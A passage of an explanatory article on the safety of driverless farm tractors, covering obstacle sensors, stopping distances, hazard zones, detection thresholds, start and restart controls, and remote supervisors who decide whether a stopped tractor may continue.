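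Deere's second-generation system detects obstacles up to 24 metres away, compared with 16 metres for the first. Moving the two cameras of a pair further apart increases their range but makes them harder to keep aligned. The new system instead uses groups of cameras with overlapping views, and the software corrects for the position of each camera in every frame. According to John Deere (2025), the kit's 16 cameras sit on the cab roof, and it fits 8R and 8RX tractors from model year 2020.5 and 9R and 9RX tractors from 2022. A separate kit adds lights to the tillage implement, because ordinary cameras need light to work.

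### Dust, darkness, rain and tall crops

Deere's tillage tractor relies on cameras, while other makers use lidar, radar or a mixture. In the second part of ISO 18497, which covers obstacle protection, ISO (2024) says that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and lists 18 typical reasons why a machine may detect a person too late or not at all. They include fog, darkness and a dirty lens, as well as less obvious ones such as clothes the same colour as the background, or a shield that blocks one of the machine's own sensors.

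Stereo cameras give a detailed picture, which helps software tell a person from a post, but their distance measurements get worse in poor conditions. *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera* reports outdoor trials of one such camera for farm machinery, in which distance errors were larger towards the sides of the picture, near the limit of the camera's range and in low light. The paper recommends keeping the area that matters for braking close to the centre of the view.

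Lidar measures distance by timing how long short pulses of laser light take to come back, as *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* explains. A pulse reflected by an object 24 metres away returns after 160 billionths of a second. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but dust and fog scatter the pulses.

The simplest lidars scan in a single flat plane, so they work poorly on rough ground. If a scanner sits half a metre up and the machine pitches forward by two degrees, the beam hits the soil about 14 metres ahead. If the machine pitches backward, the beam can pass over a child. Even on level ground, it can pass over somebody lying down.

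Radar uses radio waves, which pass through dust much better than light does, but it produces a coarser picture and detects some materials poorly. Sabanto, which makes kits that automate existing tractors, warns that its radar may miss non-metallic objects such as rocks. Branches may trigger false detections, especially on the outermost strip of the field, and the company has not yet fully established how rain affects the sensor.

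Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off. *A Color-Based Multispectral Imaging Approach for a Human Detection Camera* reports that they work well at night and are little affected by a cluttered background, but cost more than ordinary cameras and often have lower resolution. Their results also change with the surrounding temperature. On a hot afternoon, soil and clothing can be equally warm, and ISO lists a person at the same temperature as the background as a cause of missed detection.

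| Sensor | Dust | Darkness | Rain and fog | Tall crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Loses detail or the whole view | Needs lights, and distance errors grow | Blurred outlines, drops on the lens | Leaves block the view |
| Lidar | Weakened, with some false echoes | Works well | Fog can cause false detections | Leaves block the beam and may count as an obstacle |
| Radar | Works well | Works well | Usually better than light, but depends on the unit | Plants may cause false detections |
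| Thermal camera | Thick dust weakens the image | Works well | Weaker image, and wet clothes hide body heat | Leaves hide most of the body's heat |

These differences are difficult to quantify. *Intelligent Sensing and Adaptive Control for Low-Loss Soybean Harvesting*, a review of harvesting technology, found that studies of cameras and lidar did not consistently measure how much accuracy the sensors lost to dust, changing light or dense leaves. Those studies were about sensing the crop, but a buyer comparing systems for detecting people would want the same information. The review calls for matched tests of a camera alone, a lidar alone and the two together.

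Makers combine sensors so that one works in conditions where another doesn't. Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* describes the 2024 version of PTx Trimble's OutRun, a kit that lets a tractor pull a grain cart to and from a combine without a driver. The kit uses radar for dusty conditions and lidar for the night, which suits harvest work because combines raise a lot of dust and often run after dark. When it detects an obstacle, the tractor slows down, then stops if the obstacle does not move away. Once the kit has downloaded the field map, it needs no internet connection, so the tractor can stop without a phone signal. Farm Show gives no detection range for OutRun, and without one a buyer cannot work out how fast the tractor can safely go.

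A second sensor doesn't help much if the same thing blocks both. Dust affects lidar and radar differently, but dense maize hides a crouching person from cameras, lidar and thermal cameras.

### Stopping distance

As in the earlier example of a tractor nearing its boundary, a machine covers ground both before its brakes act and while it is braking. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration, or how quickly the machine loses speed once they do.

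Suppose a tractor is moving at 6.7 metres a second, the delay before braking is half a second and the brakes slow it by 3 metres per second squared. It travels 3.35 metres before the brakes act and another 7.5 metres while braking, or about 11 metres in total. If the brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second squared, it needs about 26 metres. That is more than the 24-metre range reported for Deere's second-generation system, so the tractor would hit a person even if it detected them at the limit of that range.

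The delay and both braking figures are assumptions, not measurements of Deere's tractor, and 6.7 metres a second is fast for most field work. The weaker braking figure is still realistic for a tractor with a heavy trailer. A grain cart with 1,000 bushels of maize carries about 25 tonnes of grain. If the cart has no brakes, a 15-tonne tractor that slows by 3 metres per second squared on its own has to stop 40 tonnes with the same braking force. Its deceleration falls to about 1.1 metres per second squared, and the weight of the empty cart would lower it further. A 10% downhill slope would reduce it by about another 1 metre per second squared, leaving almost no deceleration. Wet grass and loose soil also reduce grip, although a cultivator with its tines in the ground helps to slow the tractor.

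Speed affects stopping distance much more than most drivers would expect. The table uses the same half-second delay, and its slowest speed is close to the 2.5 miles an hour at which Deere's autonomous orchard tractor sprays trees.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 3 m/s | 3 m | 6 m |
| 6.7 m/s | 11 m | 26 m |

Vision Systems Design reports that the longer range of Deere's upgraded system allows the machines to drive 40% faster and pull implements twice as wide. The range grew by 50%, but by the same equation, a 40% increase in speed nearly doubles the braking distance (1.4² = 1.96). With the same brakes and the same delay, the faster machine therefore has proportionally less room to spare than the old one. It may still be safe, because the first generation may have had plenty of room or the new system may react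 faster, but the longer range alone doesn't show that it is.

A machine with a detection range of 24 metres, half a second of delay and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared could travel at up to about 6.4 metres a second and still stop in time. Even this limit includes no time for the software to recognise the person, and no gap between the person and the machine once it stops.

### Warning and hazard zones

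A person can also walk into the machine's path after it has started to brake. With the stronger braking, a tractor moving at 6.7 metres a second takes 2.7 seconds to stop, made up of half a second of delay and 2.2 seconds of braking. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 4.4 metres. Someone who is four metres to the side of the tractor's path when the sensors detect them can therefore walk in front of it before it stops.

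This sets the width of the hazard zone, the inner area in which the machine must stop if it detects a person. The zone has to cover the full width of the machine or implement plus 4.4 metres on each side, or about 21 metres for a cultivator 12 metres wide. It also has to run along the sides of the implement, because a person can walk into a moving cultivator from the side. With the weaker braking, the tractor takes 7.2 seconds to stop, and the margin on each side grows to 11.5 metres. The margin has to be wider still for a running child.

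A zone that wide is hard to cover with one camera. A person at its edge and 11 metres ahead is about 44 degrees off the centre line. *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera* advises against relying on anything beyond 35 degrees for the stereo camera in the outdoor trials. Several cameras facing different directions can cover the whole zone, which is one reason to mount 16 of them on a machine's roof.

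A person approaching from the side is also the greatest risk with some much smaller machines. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) deals with a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people. An earlier hazard analysis found that the most dangerous case was a person approaching undetected from the side while the robot moved from one row to the next.

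Designers can surround the hazard zone with a warning zone, in which a detected person triggers an alarm. Some machines also slow down, as OutRun does when it detects an obstacle. Slowing down shrinks the hazard zone. A tractor that has dropped from 6.7 to 3 metres a second needs 3 metres to stop instead of 11, and a person walking in from the side covers 2.4 metres in that time instead of 4.4. Errors also cause less disruption, because a tractor that slows for a bird loses a few seconds and carries on by itself. But even with the stronger braking, the tractor covers about 9 metres while it reacts and slows down, so the warning zone has to begin well beyond the hazard zone. A short-range sensor may not reach far enough to cover both zones.

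### Tests with a dummy

ISO lists detection and braking tests among the ways to check a machine. Annexes to the fourth part of ISO 18497 cover test objects and weather conditions, and list physical properties testers can consider, such as colour and electrical conductivity. Conductivity matters for radar because a human body is mostly salty water and reflects radio waves more strongly than an empty plastic dummy.

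Rain and fog trials check whether the machine still detects an obstacle in bad weather. agrifoodTEF offers these trials in Clermont-Ferrand, France, where engineers record both missed and false detections. As in the French boundary test, the manufacturer's representative sets up the system, so the results apply to a well-adjusted machine.

A dummy in plain view is a reasonable substitute for an adult standing still, but tests with one provide no evidence about how the tractor responds to a person who is lying down, hidden in the crop or moving. A child running through maize is both hidden and moving, and a worker who has collapsed may be lying behind a row of plants.

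British testers have tried to fill part of this gap. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) includes moving and partly hidden people, and testers record the distance, angle, light and degree of concealment for each attempt. They report a detection rate for each scenario as well as an overall rate. The scenario rates are useful because a robot could detect every standing adult, miss most people behind plants and still have a respectable overall rate.

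A companion test, ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), measures how quickly a robot reacts and how much space is left when it stops. Testers run each trial at least five times, with an obstacle either already on the path or introduced five seconds before the robot arrives. The tractor in the example above stops in 2.7 seconds, so it could pass this test easily and still hit somebody who stepped out from behind a hedge two seconds ahead of it.

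The most thorough weather test ran outdoors on a German farm site. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 detection systems from eight manufacturers, including lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and several kinds of camera. A rig moved a child-sized dummy through each system's intended detection area at up to 2.3 metres a second and recorded every six milliseconds whether the system reported an object. The test ran every three hours, day and night, and also when rain or fog arrived. Over 250 days, it produced more than 6,000 measurements for each system.

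The researchers then compared the area in which each system detected the dummy with the area specified in its settings. For one lidar, fog that cut visibility below 200 metres made the detection area much larger than specified, because the sensor detected the fog as well as the dummy. On a farm, those detections would cause false stops. The same lidar's detection area matched its settings better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320. At 6.7 metres a second, the difference between the two times is about 1.6 metres of travel.

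The researchers designed the rig around a driverless feed mixer, so it moved the sensors at no more than 2 metres a second. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the sensors would perform on a fast tractor on rough ground. Meltebrink and colleagues also point out that a sensor can meet the standards for reliable control systems and still be unsuitable for detecting people. Those standards deal with equipment faults, and a lidar that misses a person in fog may have no fault.

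### People in real fields and orchards

Plants and unusual postures also make people harder to detect away from the test site. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an autonomous tractor, built by Griepentrog and colleagues, with a horizontal lidar on the front that could stop it through a relay. The lidar detected people who were standing upright, but nobody knew whether it would detect a person who had fallen or was tying a shoelace. It failed when weeds hid an object. In an orchard, trees, posts, bins and parked tractors can also partly hide a person. The tractor had blind spots at the sides, at the rear and below the front sensors, so its developers restricted people's access to the area while it was working.

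Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University have published images of people in orange and apple orchards so that other researchers can test their detection software. The images, available through the National Robotics Engineering Center's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, include people partly hidden by vegetation and people in unusual postures.

Some of the clearest recent figures on detecting hidden people come from aircraft. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a thermal system that flew about 35 metres up and found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees (90%), with one false alert over eight flights. A detector using ordinary colour video did much worse in a real search. Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker. Although it had scored well on a standard set of images, it produced no useful lead, missed members of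 the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

These results add to the evidence that a person who is still and partly hidden is hard for a colour camera to detect, and they suggest that a farmer should give little weight to a high score on a standard set of images. The results do not transfer directly to a tractor, because its cameras look across the crop instead of down on it and it has a second or two to react. A drone with a thermal camera could check a field for people before the tractor starts, but it would not detect anyone who walked in later.

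### The detection threshold

Detection software usually gives each possible person a score, and the machine stops if the score is above a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, an adult in the open might score 0.95, a man half hidden by maize 0.40 and a fence post with a jacket on it 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the tractor stops for the adult but drives on towards the hidden man. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it stop for the man, but also for the post. No threshold will make it stop for the man and ignore the post, because the post has the higher score. Telling them apart requires a better sensor or better software.

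Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed detections but increases false stops. Researchers plot one against the other to compare programs. The National Robotics Engineering Center averages each program's detection rate over false-positive rates between one in a thousand and one in ten. That range is useful for ranking software, but a farm machine needs far fewer false positives. If the rate applies to each image and the tractor analyses ten images a second, a rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm every 100 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one in a ten-hour day would require a rate of one in 360,000.

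One remedy is to stop only when several images in a row show a person, since a shadow that looks like a leg in one image may not in the next. But waiting for two more images at ten a second adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, during which a machine moving at 6.7 metres a second travels another 1.3 metres. Waiting also does little to prevent stops for the post, which will look like a person in every image.

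A detection rate for single images can understate or overstate the chance of detecting a person in time. With a range of 24 metres and a stopping distance of 11, the tractor has about two seconds, or 20 images, in which to detect somebody standing ahead. Software that misses a fifth of people in single images would almost certainly detect that person in time if its misses were independent from one image to the next. But they usually aren't, and if leaves cover a man lying in the crop, the software may miss him in all 20 images.

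Combining two sensors still requires a trade-off between missed people and false stops. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of people, independently of each other, and each cause two false stops a day. If either one can stop the tractor, the two together miss only 0.25% of people but may cause four false stops a day. If both have to agree, false stops become rare, but the share of people missed rises to nearly 10%.

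The detection threshold should be low, because a missed detection can kill someone, while a false stop only delays work by some minutes. It can't be arbitrarily low, because somebody has to decide after each stop whether the tractor may go on, and after 30 false stops that person may not look carefully at the next one. Better sensors are the most attractive solution. SICK's *From dust to trust* says that false stops became rarer on Agrointelli's Robotti field robot after it switched to a safety radar, but SICK sells the radar.

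Other remedies for false stops give up some protection. Sabanto plans to let users define zones in the radar's view for the system to ignore, which would prevent false detections there but also leave the machine unable to detect a person in those zones. ISO requires designers to restrict adjustments outside the manufacturer's limits, so that a farmer tired of false stops cannot keep lowering the sensitivity until they end.

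## Starting, stopping and restarting a machine

Every false stop is followed by a restart, which can hurt somebody who has walked up to the machine in the meantime. Designers therefore make machines easier to stop than to start. One push of a button should stop a tractor without a confirmation prompt, while starting it takes at least one deliberate action, and often two.

### Why stopping is easier than starting

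The difference comes from what an error costs on each side. Let p be the chance that somebody gets hurt if the machine keeps moving, H the cost of the injury and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice if

pH > C

which is the same as p > C/H. If a needless stop costs $100 in lost work and a serious injury costs $5 million, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of injury is above 1 in 50,000. A farmhand who only thinks he heard a shout should press the button.

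Requiring confirmation to stop a machine would prevent some needless stops but delay the necessary ones. If pressing again takes one second, a tractor moving at 6.7 metres a second travels another 6.7 metres, on top of the 11 metres it needs to stop with good brakes. Requiring confirmation to start delays work by only a second, and it may prevent the machine from moving while somebody has an arm in the implement.

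Under the EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose, with an exception for automatic operation. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop buttons. Stop controls must also take priority over start controls, but on a mobile machine this rule covers only the tools, and separate braking rules cover travel.

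*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires developers of high-risk systems to justify in detail any restriction on who can use the stop function. On a farm, a visitor or a child may be the first to notice that somebody is in danger, so a stop button that needs a password would be hard to justify.

Many farmers already know this arrangement from automatic steering. A driver can disengage John Deere's version just by turning the steering wheel. On machines with a seat switch, it also disengages once the driver has been out of the seat for more than seven seconds. That delay suits a driver who stands up to look behind, but it is less suitable for one who has fallen out, because a tractor moving at 3 metres a second covers 21 metres in that time.

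### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine is not always safe, for example on a slope. PTx Trimble's *Your questions about OutRun* (2025) gives 15 degrees as the steepest incline for its driverless grain cart. If an emergency stop cut the power on that slope and the brakes needed power to hold, the tractor would accelerate downhill at about 2.5 metres per second squared, ignoring rolling resistance, and roll about five metres in the first two seconds. Designers can avoid this by using spring-applied brakes that need power to release, so they hold the tractor still if power is lost.

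*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) covers two-legged robots, which fall over if a stop cuts their power. Their designers therefore define the safe state as standing still and balanced. For a tractor, the safe state would be stationary with the brakes on, the PTO disengaged and any raised implement held up.

A tractor that stops for a plastic bag on a public road at night may be hit from behind. C in the formula then includes possible deaths, so the machine needs better evidence before it stops by itself. Makers have mostly avoided this problem by keeping driverless tractors off the road. In 2023 Salah Issa, who directs the University of Illinois's farm safety programme, told AgUpdate that as far as he knew, autonomous tractors were certified only for fields.

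A button on the side of a tractor should stop it at once, without asking for confirmation, even on a road, because anybody who presses it is close enough for the tractor to hurt them. If the tractor is stopping because it has detected a minor fault, it may have time to pull onto the verge first.

### Controls that require a deliberate act

Designers can build a form of confirmation into the control. This works well against slips, in which someone does something they didn't intend, such as knocking the PTO lever with an elbow. It works badly against mistakes, in which the action was intended but the intention was wrong.

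Suppose each of two buttons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being knocked accidentally on any day. If the knocks are independent, the chance that both buttons are knocked on the same day is 1 in a million. But a farmer who wrongly believes that everybody is clear will press both on purpose, so the second button gives no protection against that mistake.

**Hold-to-run controls** keep a machine working only while somebody holds them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires one on walk-behind rotary mowers, and the blade must stop within three seconds of the user letting go. Restarting it takes two separate actions, according to a CPSC summary of the rule. The control stops the blade if the user falls or walks away to clear the grass chute. It doesn't protect a child in front of the mower if the user doesn't see the child and keeps holding the control bar. A user can also defeat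 it by tying the bar down.

A driverless machine can be designed to stop if its computer crashes. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes a tractor whose computer had to renew a signal at least every 128 milliseconds. If the signal lapsed, control returned to the manual pedals, and the tractor halted because no driver was pressing them. A tractor moving at 3 metres a second travels 38 cm in 128 milliseconds. The signal does not protect people if the computer is working normally but fails to detect them, because the computer will keep renewing it.

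**Two-hand controls**, common on log splitters, require the user to keep each hand on a separate button, which keeps both hands clear of the moving part. The buttons must also be far enough away that the user can't reach the part before it stops. If a hand moves at 1.6 metres a second and the wedge takes half a second to stop, the buttons should be at least 80 cm from the wedge. The control doesn't protect the hands of a helper, who is often the person steadying the log.

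**Enabling switches** permit movement without starting it. The usual type has three positions and allows movement only while the user holds it in the middle one. Movement stops if the user lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. Somebody who has to adjust an implement while it turns slowly could carry one. The switch must also block commands from elsewhere, such as a colleague's tablet. When a machine has to run with a guard removed, the Machinery Regulation similarly requires that other control modes be off and that dangerous functions run only while somebody holds a control. An enabling switch still offers little protection to a second person standing within reach of the implement.

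**Held power take-off (PTO) switches** are common on the rear mudguards of tractors, where a farmer can watch the implement while starting it. Typically the farmer must hold the button for a few seconds before the PTO stays engaged, and letting go sooner stops it. This prevents a start when somebody brushes against the button, and gives the farmer a moment to notice that something is wrong. It doesn't protect a person whose sleeve is already touching the shaft, or help the farmer see a colleague on the far side of the implement.

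*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1788* (2016), which amends the approval rules for tractors, makes the shut-off easier than the start. The driver must always be able to shut off the PTO from the driving position, and that command overrides the outside switch. Starting the engine while standing on the ground requires one additional control. Manufacturers must also protect the starter terminals so that nobody can bridge them with a screwdriver. Bridging them bypasses the interlock that prevents a start in gear, and the person doing it may be standing in front of the rear wheel.

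### Starting a driverless tractor

None of these controls fits a tractor that works for hours with nobody near it. Makers instead spread the confirmation over several steps, some at the machine and some away from it. A typical sequence, combining features of systems now on sale, goes like this:

1. A farmer brings the tractor to the field, attaches the implement and walks around both.
2. The farmer switches to autonomous mode in the cab, climbs down and arms the tractor with a button on its outside.
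3. The farmer walks clear.
4. From a phone or tablet, the farmer commands the start.
5. The tractor scans its surroundings and gives a signal.
6. If the scan finds nothing in the way, the tractor moves off.

On a tractor fitted with OutRun, a console in the cab engages what PTx Trimble calls autonomous ready mode, and buttons on each side of the tractor arm it or shut it off in an emergency. The combine driver then calls the grain cart from an iPad. John Deere's tillage tractor starts, scans for obstacles, signals "all clear" if it finds none, and begins the planned work.

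The walk-around and the scan cover different places. Cameras on the cab roof may miss somebody crouching under the implement, but a farmer walking past would probably notice them. The scan is more recent than the walk-around, but with a range of 24 metres in every direction it covers only about 0.18 hectares, less than half of one per cent of a 40-hectare field. People elsewhere in the field depend on the tractor detecting them as it works.

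The arming button is on the machine, so pressing it confirms that somebody was there. That person may not have looked underneath, and the field may no longer be clear when the start command arrives. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers nearly a kilometre in ten minutes, so a child who was out of sight when the farmer armed the tractor could be beside it ten minutes later. Designers can make the arming lapse after a few minutes, which leaves less time for someone to approach but doesn't rule it out. They could also require the farmer to press a button on each side, which would at least force a walk around part of the machine.

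An autonomous grain cart may wait at the edge of the field and set off for the combine dozens of times a day, often with nobody beside it to check that it is safe to start. PTx Trimble notes that an operator still has to unload the grain at the truck. While that person is working, a call from the combine must not move the tractor. Under the Machinery Regulation, the selected control mode overrides every other mode except the emergency stop, so a tractor in manual mode should not respond to calls from the combine's iPad. This matters more now that OutRun supports several harvesters and carts in one field, according to PTx Trimble, because one combine driver could call a cart that another had parked for inspection.

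Raven Industries' *OMNiDRIVE™ Installation, Provisioning, and Operation Manual* (2021), for a rival grain-cart system, relies heavily on the user. Users must inspect the tractor and cart daily, test the emergency stops, and check that the path is clear before the tractor moves. Farmers must also teach people working nearby to use a lockout switch on the tractor. If the switch keeps the tractor off until somebody turns it back at the machine, it serves the same purpose as the driver pocketing the key. A user who accepts a planned route on the screen also accepts "all responsibility" for the machine's operation, but this step gives them no new information about whether anybody is in the way.

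A warning signal before a machine starts helps only if people have time to act on it. Somebody kneeling at the centre of a 12-metre cultivator might need two seconds to stand up and nearly four more to walk six metres to the side, so a three-second beep would be too short. A person whose clothing has caught can't leave and needs a stop button within reach. *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* describes a petition in which Monarch, a maker of electric tractors, proposed such buttons on both sides and the rear. Staff of the California board listed starting and restarting among the matters that the state still had to settle.

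For machines in general, the Machinery Regulation requires a warning if the operator can't see that the danger zone is empty and the machine can't check by itself. For mobile machines, this requirement applies only to reversing. That limit makes sense when a driver can see ahead, but less so when the cab is empty.

### Resetting an emergency stop

After somebody presses an emergency stop, the button normally stays in and the stop remains active until a person resets it. Resetting it should allow the machine to be started again but should not start it. The Machinery Regulation sets this rule for emergency stops in general, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* applies it to a humanoid robot, citing two international standards.

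If resetting a tractor's stop button also restarted the machine, the person turning the button back would be the first in danger, because they would be standing within arm's reach of the wheels. Other people could be in danger too. Suppose a worker stops a driverless tractor and crawls under the cultivator to free a stone. A colleague finds the button pressed in, assumes somebody left it that way, and turns it back. If starting requires a separate command, the tractor stays where it is, and the colleague still has to walk clear and look around before giving the command. The colleague might skip that look, so the worker is safer still with the lockout switch on.

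The same danger arises when power or a data link returns. A tractor that has stopped because it lost its connection looks broken, and a farmhand may start to examine it. If the tractor drove off as soon as the signal came back, it would do so without anyone having decided that it was safe. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that a machine not start unexpectedly when power or communication is interrupted or restored.

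### What a restart costs

Sending a person to the machine after every stop is the safest rule, but it wastes the most time. If a farmer 800 metres away walks to the tractor, spends two minutes checking it and walks back, the tractor stands idle for about 10 minutes and the farmer loses about 19. A 12-metre cultivator moving at 2.5 metres a second would have worked 1.8 hectares in those 10 minutes.

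Walking out to check the tractor after each stop is a small burden when there are three or four stops in 1,200 acres, as on the Ledford family's farm. With 30 false stops in a day, the tractor would stand idle for more than five hours and the farmer would spend more than nine hours walking and checking. Driving out in a pickup shortens the trips but still interrupts whatever else the farmer is doing.

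Issa told AgUpdate that an operator needs to find out why a tractor has stopped before it continues. He added that a farmer who has to keep going back saves no time, and may eventually think about turning off the sensors. A remote start button makes it easier to restart the tractor without looking, which saves the farmer 19 minutes each time but puts someone else in danger.

Mower rules show how designers can make it easier to resume work after a safety stop. On a mower with only a manual starter, the blade control generally has to stop the blade while the engine keeps running, according to the American rule on PocketLaw. The user can then move a branch without pulling the starter cord again. LegalFix notes that Congress had exceptions added in 1981. A mower may stop its engine too if the starting controls are within 24 inches (61 cm) of the top of the handles, which keeps them close to where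 the user already stands, or if it has a foot shield all the way round.

### Resuming automatically or on command

A machine can avoid most of the trips by resuming work itself once an obstacle has gone. OutRun does this for moving obstacles. The tractor waits until the path is clear, and PTx Trimble says the system alerts the combine driver only if absolutely necessary. The Machinery Regulation allows machines in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, notes that the specification for industrial robots working near people also permits automatic resumption after some monitored stops, under defined conditions.

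Automatic resumption can fail because the sensors may lose a person who is still there. Suppose the software analyses ten images a second and misses a standing person in 5% of them, with each miss independent of the others. If the tractor moved off at the first image in which the software detected nobody, it would do so after two seconds on average, with the person still in front of it. Requiring five consecutive seconds without a detection would practically rule this out for somebody in plain view, but not for somebody who has bent down behind a row of maize.

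A cautious design would therefore look for evidence that the obstacle has left, and treat one that has merely disappeared as still present. It would also choose the way of restarting according to the reason for the stop:

| Why the machine stopped | How it restarts |
|---|---|
| A deer or a vehicle crossed, and the sensors followed it out of the hazard zone | By itself, after a pause and a signal, slowly at first |
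| A person was in the way and then disappeared from view | On command, after somebody has found out where the person went |
| A person came close enough to touch the machine | On command, after somebody has checked around and under it |
| The machine detected a fault in a safety system | On command, after repair and a check |
| Somebody pressed an emergency stop | After a reset at the machine and a separate start command |

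Sorting stops in this way is only as reliable as the software's ability to tell a deer from a person. It also leaves people fewer stops to deal with, so they have more time to look properly at each one. Waiting for a command adds protection only if the person giving it knows something the sensors have not detected. A farmer standing beside the tractor can look under the cultivator, while one in a combine half a mile away may see only images from the cameras that lost track of the man in the maize.

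## Remote supervisors who decide whether a stopped machine may go on

When a driverless tractor stops for something its software can't identify, a remote supervisor usually has to decide from a few pictures whether it may continue. The supervisor may be the farmer, a combine driver or an employee of a technology company. Whether the decision is safe depends on what the pictures show and how carefully the supervisor looks at them.

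### From the stop to the decision

The sequence is similar on most systems:

1. The machine makes a protective stop.
2. It sends pictures of whatever is in its way.
3. A person judges what the pictures show.
4. That person releases the machine, gives it a new route or sends somebody to the field.

EU law calls the means of overseeing an autonomous machine remotely a supervisory function. Releasing a stopped machine to continue on its path suits a shadow or a patch of dust. Rerouting it leaves a small area unworked but is safer if the supervisor mistakes a crouching man for a rock. The tractor then steers around the man, although a wide implement may still swing towards him. Visiting the machine takes longest, but it is the only way to look behind the obstacle.

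The idea of having a remote supervisor decide whether a stopped machine may go on is more than 20 years old. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, describes an early system whose designers preferred false stops to missed obstacles and relied on "remote troubleshooters" to tell false stops from necessary ones. The display marked the part of the picture that the software had classified as an obstacle. The mark saves time, but it may draw attention away from a person elsewhere in the picture.

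When John Deere launched its driverless tractor, several reviewers independently checked the tractor's images after a stop before anybody notified the farmer, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). If they all judged the stop a false alarm, they restarted the tractor, and the whole process took about 23 seconds. If there was a real object, the farmer chose whether to reroute the tractor or go to it.

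In 2023 Deere bought SparkAI, a New York company that did this kind of review and had already worked for Deere for a few years. According to Miller, the farmer received a report of the stops at the end of the job instead of dealing with each one. This spared the farmer many interruptions but left the person most likely to know who was in the field with no say in most restarts.

What happens after a tractor stops in Deere's current system depends on why it stopped. Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviews Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at a Deere dealer. Zima says a tractor that stops for dust restarts by itself once the dust clears. If there is an object it can't drive over, the tractor sends five pictures to Blue River, Deere's robotics subsidiary, which decides whether the tractor can go around it or needs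 an operator. If the tractor encounters a person or a vehicle, an operator has to come back to the field.

Kramer instead says that in the second case the farmer tells the tractor what to do by phone. Both accounts could be right if Blue River filters out the easy cases first. The difference would matter after an accident, when somebody has to establish who released the tractor. Neither man mentions using several independent reviewers, so Deere may have dropped that check.

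Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* (2025) reports that Deere's technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, told journalists the system was "not augmented" with a teleoperator. That is accurate if a teleoperator is someone who steers the tractor remotely. But he also said the machine does the job "without human intervention", which is hard to reconcile with sending five pictures to Blue River for a decision.

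Requiring a visit whenever the tractor detects a person is a good rule, but it works only if the software recognises the person. The reviewers receive pictures of things the software has classified as something other than a person. Anyone in those pictures is therefore likely to be lying down, half hidden or badly lit, and a reviewer may miss them for the same reasons.

### Phone, tablet and control centre

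A farmer can respond by phone from almost anywhere. Zima says the farmer could be 400 miles away, and describes one who went to his daughter's volleyball game while his tractor worked for three or four hours. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers*, a Deere manager suggests that a farmer could start the tractor and sleep through the night. Sleeping through an alert only loses working time, because the tractor stays where it is. It is more dangerous if the farmer wakes up and lets the tractor continue after a glance at the screen.

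Local knowledge gives the farmer a great advantage. He may know that a dark shape beside the hedge is a pump, or that a neighbour's children cross the field after school.

A combine driver using the iPad that controls PTx Trimble's grain cart is in the same field and can often see the cart directly, but is also operating a large machine. At 2 metres a second, a combine travels 10 metres while its driver studies a picture for five seconds. The same problem arises when a farmer directs Deere's tractor by phone from another machine, a practice described in Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025). Stopping the combine first would be safer, but Mann and colleagues point out that both machines stand idle if the driver then has to leave the combine to help the other one.

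Carbon Robotics, which makes a kit that automates existing tractors, uses a staffed control centre instead. GeekWire's *Carbon Robotics unveils AutoTractor, a self-driving platform to boost productivity on farms* reports that trained operators at the centre in Richland, Washington, can take control of a tractor. They deal with obstructions such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. The tractor has cameras facing in every direction, radar and bumper bars, and it communicates with the centre by satellite.

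The centre's operators aren't also driving a combine, so they can give a picture their full attention. But they don't know who is on the farm that day, and they can't walk out to the tractor, so somebody nearby still has to go if the pictures are unclear. Mann and colleagues also expect many farmers to be reluctant to pay outsiders to supervise and service their machines, because these farmers prefer to be self-sufficient and often need help quickly.

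*Carbon Robotics Introduces the First and Only Tractor Autonomy Solution* (AgriTechTomorrow, 2025), the company's announcement, says that operators monitor the tractors continuously, which leads to fewer stoppages. This is plausible, but continuous monitoring is tedious. In an experiment described by Mann and colleagues, people supervised a simulated sprayer, either with nothing else to do or while playing a game. Without the game, they responded to warnings faster, but most showed signs of boredom such as yawning. Over a full shift, boredom could cancel out the faster response.

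### How many machines one person can supervise

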